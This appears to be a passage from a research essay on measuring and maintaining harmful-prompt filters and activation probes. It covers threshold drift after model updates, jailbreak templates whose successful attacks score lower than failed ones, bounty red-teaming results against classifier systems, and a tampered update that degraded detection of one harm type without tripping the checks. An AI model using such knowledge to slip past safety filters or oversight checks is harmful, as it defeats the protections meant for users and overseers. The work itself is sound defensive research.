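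Shire and Kim didn't measure log-space AUROC, but it follows from the metric's definition that a uniform shift in scores leaves it unchanged. Their updates also changed the scores in ways other than a uniform shift. In the later set of tests, the change in the average harmless score predicted the new FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of cases, and including the change in spread raised this to about 90%.

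When they reset the threshold for the Mistral model in the first row to an FPR of 1%, the TPR was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update. On the second data set, the TPR fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. If the update had only shifted the scores, resetting the threshold would have restored the old TPR, so the probe's ranking must have worsened at low FPRs. Log-space AUROC would probably have shown more of this loss than ordinary AUROC did, but it still would not have reflected the fifteenfold rise in false alarms.

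It is hard to say how often a model update would substantially change the false positive rate (FPR) of a company's filter. The first group mostly compared a base model, trained only to continue text, with its chat version, and the FPR doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second group, mostly updates to existing chat models, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to a routine update, but the two groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference. When Shire and Kim read the activations at the end of the prompt instead of averaging them, three thresholds in the second group became too lax and none became too strict.

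Safety training can move a filter's false positive rate (FPR) away from its target. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on safety data and, separately, on general instructions. On a logarithmic scale, the FPR moved more than five times as far from its target with the safety data as with the general instructions, although they trained only one model on each dataset.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, also found that fine-tuning often harms old probes, while quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, mostly doesn't. By Duan's main criteria, a probe is outdated if its AUROC is below 0.70 or has fallen by at least 0.05. None of Shire and Kim's 18 probes met either criterion.

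### Resetting the threshold

A developer who has kept the harmless prompts used to set the old threshold can correct it by running them through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. In all nine comparisons of the first group, this brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method requires no new labels, but a target well below 1% needs far more stored prompts than the 1,000 used here.

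A developer can check whether a reset is necessary by counting how many stored prompts the old threshold now flags. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate based on the mean and spread of all the stored scores:

$$\frac{\text{FPR after}}{\text{FPR before}}\approx\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

Here $T$ is the threshold, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities after it, and $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. If $T$ is $2.33\sigma_0$ above $\mu_0$, and the update raises the mean by $0.5\sigma_0$ and the standard deviation by 20%, the FPR rises about 6.4-fold.

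Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, the estimate detected 92% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, and gave no false alarm in 90% of the others. Counting did about as well, with 94% and 89%. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2% of the doublings and halvings.

The stored prompts used to reset the filter's threshold have to be free of harmful ones. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, the reset filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Those ten used up the entire 1% false-positive allowance, which pushed the threshold above nearly all other scores.

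A separate text classifier avoids this dependence on the policy model, but its scores change whenever the developer retrains it. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to correct all thresholds at once by releasing each new version of a detector with a conversion from raw scores to FPRs, fitted on harmless samples. A given output then keeps the same meaning, so other teams can keep their thresholds. In one test, the resulting FPRs were within 2.3% of their nominal values for nominal FPRs between 10% and 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%.

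Berlin assumes that harmless data change slowly compared with attacks. That assumption can fail when a filter moves from test data to real traffic. The first two systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production, both refused less than 0.1% of traffic, and one refused almost twice as large a share as the other.

The loss can be much larger when the new prompts are very different from the original ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of harmful prompts on a new dataset, WildJailbreak, where its AUROC was still 0.85. With a threshold based on harmless prompts from the original data, the detector caught only 3% of the harmful prompts, while an ideal threshold for the new data would have caught 25%.

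### Harmful requests and successful attacks

A new threshold doesn't help if the labels measure the wrong thing. Most jailbreak test sets label a request as harmful because of what it asks for, but the damage comes from a harmful answer, and whether the request gets one also depends on the policy model. Luo and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a score that separates harmful requests from harmless ones also picks out the attacks that work.

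The score came from attention patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B, which show how strongly the model draws on different parts of its input. On held-out prompts, the score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.985. A second test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, each written both plainly and inside a jailbreak template. Llama answered every prompt, and Llama Guard 3 classified the answers as harmful or harmless.

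The templates raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. They also made harmful requests harder for the detector to distinguish from harmless ones, lowering its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803.

Of the 100 harmful requests in templates, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. The successful ones tended to have lower scores. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher score only 22% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 34%. The published rates imply these counts for a filter based on the score:

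| | Actual FPR of 5.7% | Actual FPR of 11.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks blocked, out of 73 | 31 | 59 |
| Successful attacks blocked, out of 27 | 4 | 8 |
| TPR over all 100 harmful requests | 35% | 67% |
| TPR over successful attacks only | 15% | 30% |

Raising the FPR from 5.7% to 11.1% makes the filter catch 32 more harmful requests, but only four of them would have drawn a harmful answer. Log-space AUROC gives equal weight to all 100 requests, so a better score could come entirely from catching more attacks that would have failed anyway. The filter is still useful, since at the lower FPR it blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have.

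The ranking may be reversed because the model refuses obviously harmful requests, which also get high scores, so the requests that succeed are those that look less harmful. The ranking was also reversed for harmful requests without a template, which fits this explanation. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that templates may hide signs of harm and separately make the model more willing to comply.

Llama Guard, used as a separate classifier of the same prompts, ranked successes and failures no better than chance, but it didn't rank them in reverse. On 350 other prompts from WildJailbreak, it had an AUROC of 0.625 for success, compared with 0.359 for the internal score. A separate classifier may therefore have an advantage over detectors that read the policy model's internals, and a comparison based on request labels would not show it. But Llama Guard also supplied the success labels, which may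 have improved its result.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 27 successes and no human checked the labels. A second automated judge counted just 14 of the 27 as successes, although the ranking was equally reversed under its labels. Luo and colleagues tested all nine combinations of three scores and three target models. Successes ranked clearly below failures in six and clearly above them in none. On Mistral, which gave harmful answers to 70% of the requests in templates, Llama's score separated successes from failures at close to chance level.

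A classifier can also be trained to predict whether an attack will succeed instead of whether the request is harmful. One that used the same internal signals predicted success with an AUROC of 0.930 on the templated requests and 0.725 on WildJailbreak. But success labels depend on the policy model, its settings and the judge, and an attack that fails today may work on the next model. Labels based on the request stay valid longer, and blocking a failed attack does no harm to ordinary users. It seems best to use request-based labels for log-space AUROC and to report separately the TPR on attacks that worked against the current model.

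### Attackers who adapt

Even a test set of successful attacks covers only those that somebody has already tried. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, the human attackers whose prompts went into the test set were targeting Claude 3.5 models, and they had no access to or knowledge of the study's probes and retrained layers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse relative to separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. They say the classifiers need red-teaming before anyone can judge how robust they are.

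The TPR on a fixed test set is an average over known attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A person who learns from each refusal should do better, and can then reuse a successful method on other questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports tests against people who could adapt their attacks. Anthropic gave outside red-teamers access to the guarded models and offered up to \$35,000 for a method that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer was successful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from an unguarded model. A method that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

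| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. Dividing results by the number of attempts adjusts for the campaigns' different sizes.

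The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of producing one or none. The differences among the three newer systems could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. It made these changes to get better attacks, so the changes may have made the newer systems look worse.

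Participants in the bounty programme found no method that worked across the questions against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A report that nobody found such a method is therefore informative only if it includes who tried, for how long and with what help.

Red-teaming can also measure the quality of the answers an attacker gets. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks designed to evade classifiers. A missed attack lowers the TPR by the same amount whether the answer is useful or badly garbled.

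Attacks on the complete system can also reveal faults outside the classifier. Anthropic found that software bugs sometimes let harmful requests through, and a classifier with a better log-space AUROC wouldn't have fixed them. But developers still need stored attacks to compare dozens of designs, because a campaign of many hundreds of hours is too slow.

### What to report beside log-space AUROC

A developer should report the realised FPR (or the refusal rate as a stand-in) on recent traffic at the threshold in use, with a confidence interval, the date and the model version. The developer should measure the FPR again after every update to the policy model or the classifier, and periodically between updates because traffic also changes.

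It also helps to break the FPR down by kind of request. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall FPR rose by 17%, but the probe flagged safe requests that sound dangerous 2.2 times as often.

The TPR at the same threshold should be broken down by type of harm. If $s_k$ is the share of harmful examples that belong to type $k$, and $L_k$ is the log-space AUROC for that type against the same harmless examples, the overall score is

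$$L=\sum_k s_k L_k$$

A type of harm that makes up 2% of the harmful examples can lower the overall score by at most 0.02, even if the filter stops catching it. Shire and Kim caused such a failure by tampering with a model update. In three of five attempts on one type of harm, detection fell by at least ten percentage points without triggering either the AUROC check or the estimated FPR check. A check using 47 to 99 secret, labelled harmful prompts per type revealed the loss every time, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack's results.

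The red-team results should cover the complete system at its deployed threshold. They should include the number of hours and attempts, what the attackers knew about the filter, what counted as a success, how much the best attack achieved, and the rate of vulnerabilities.
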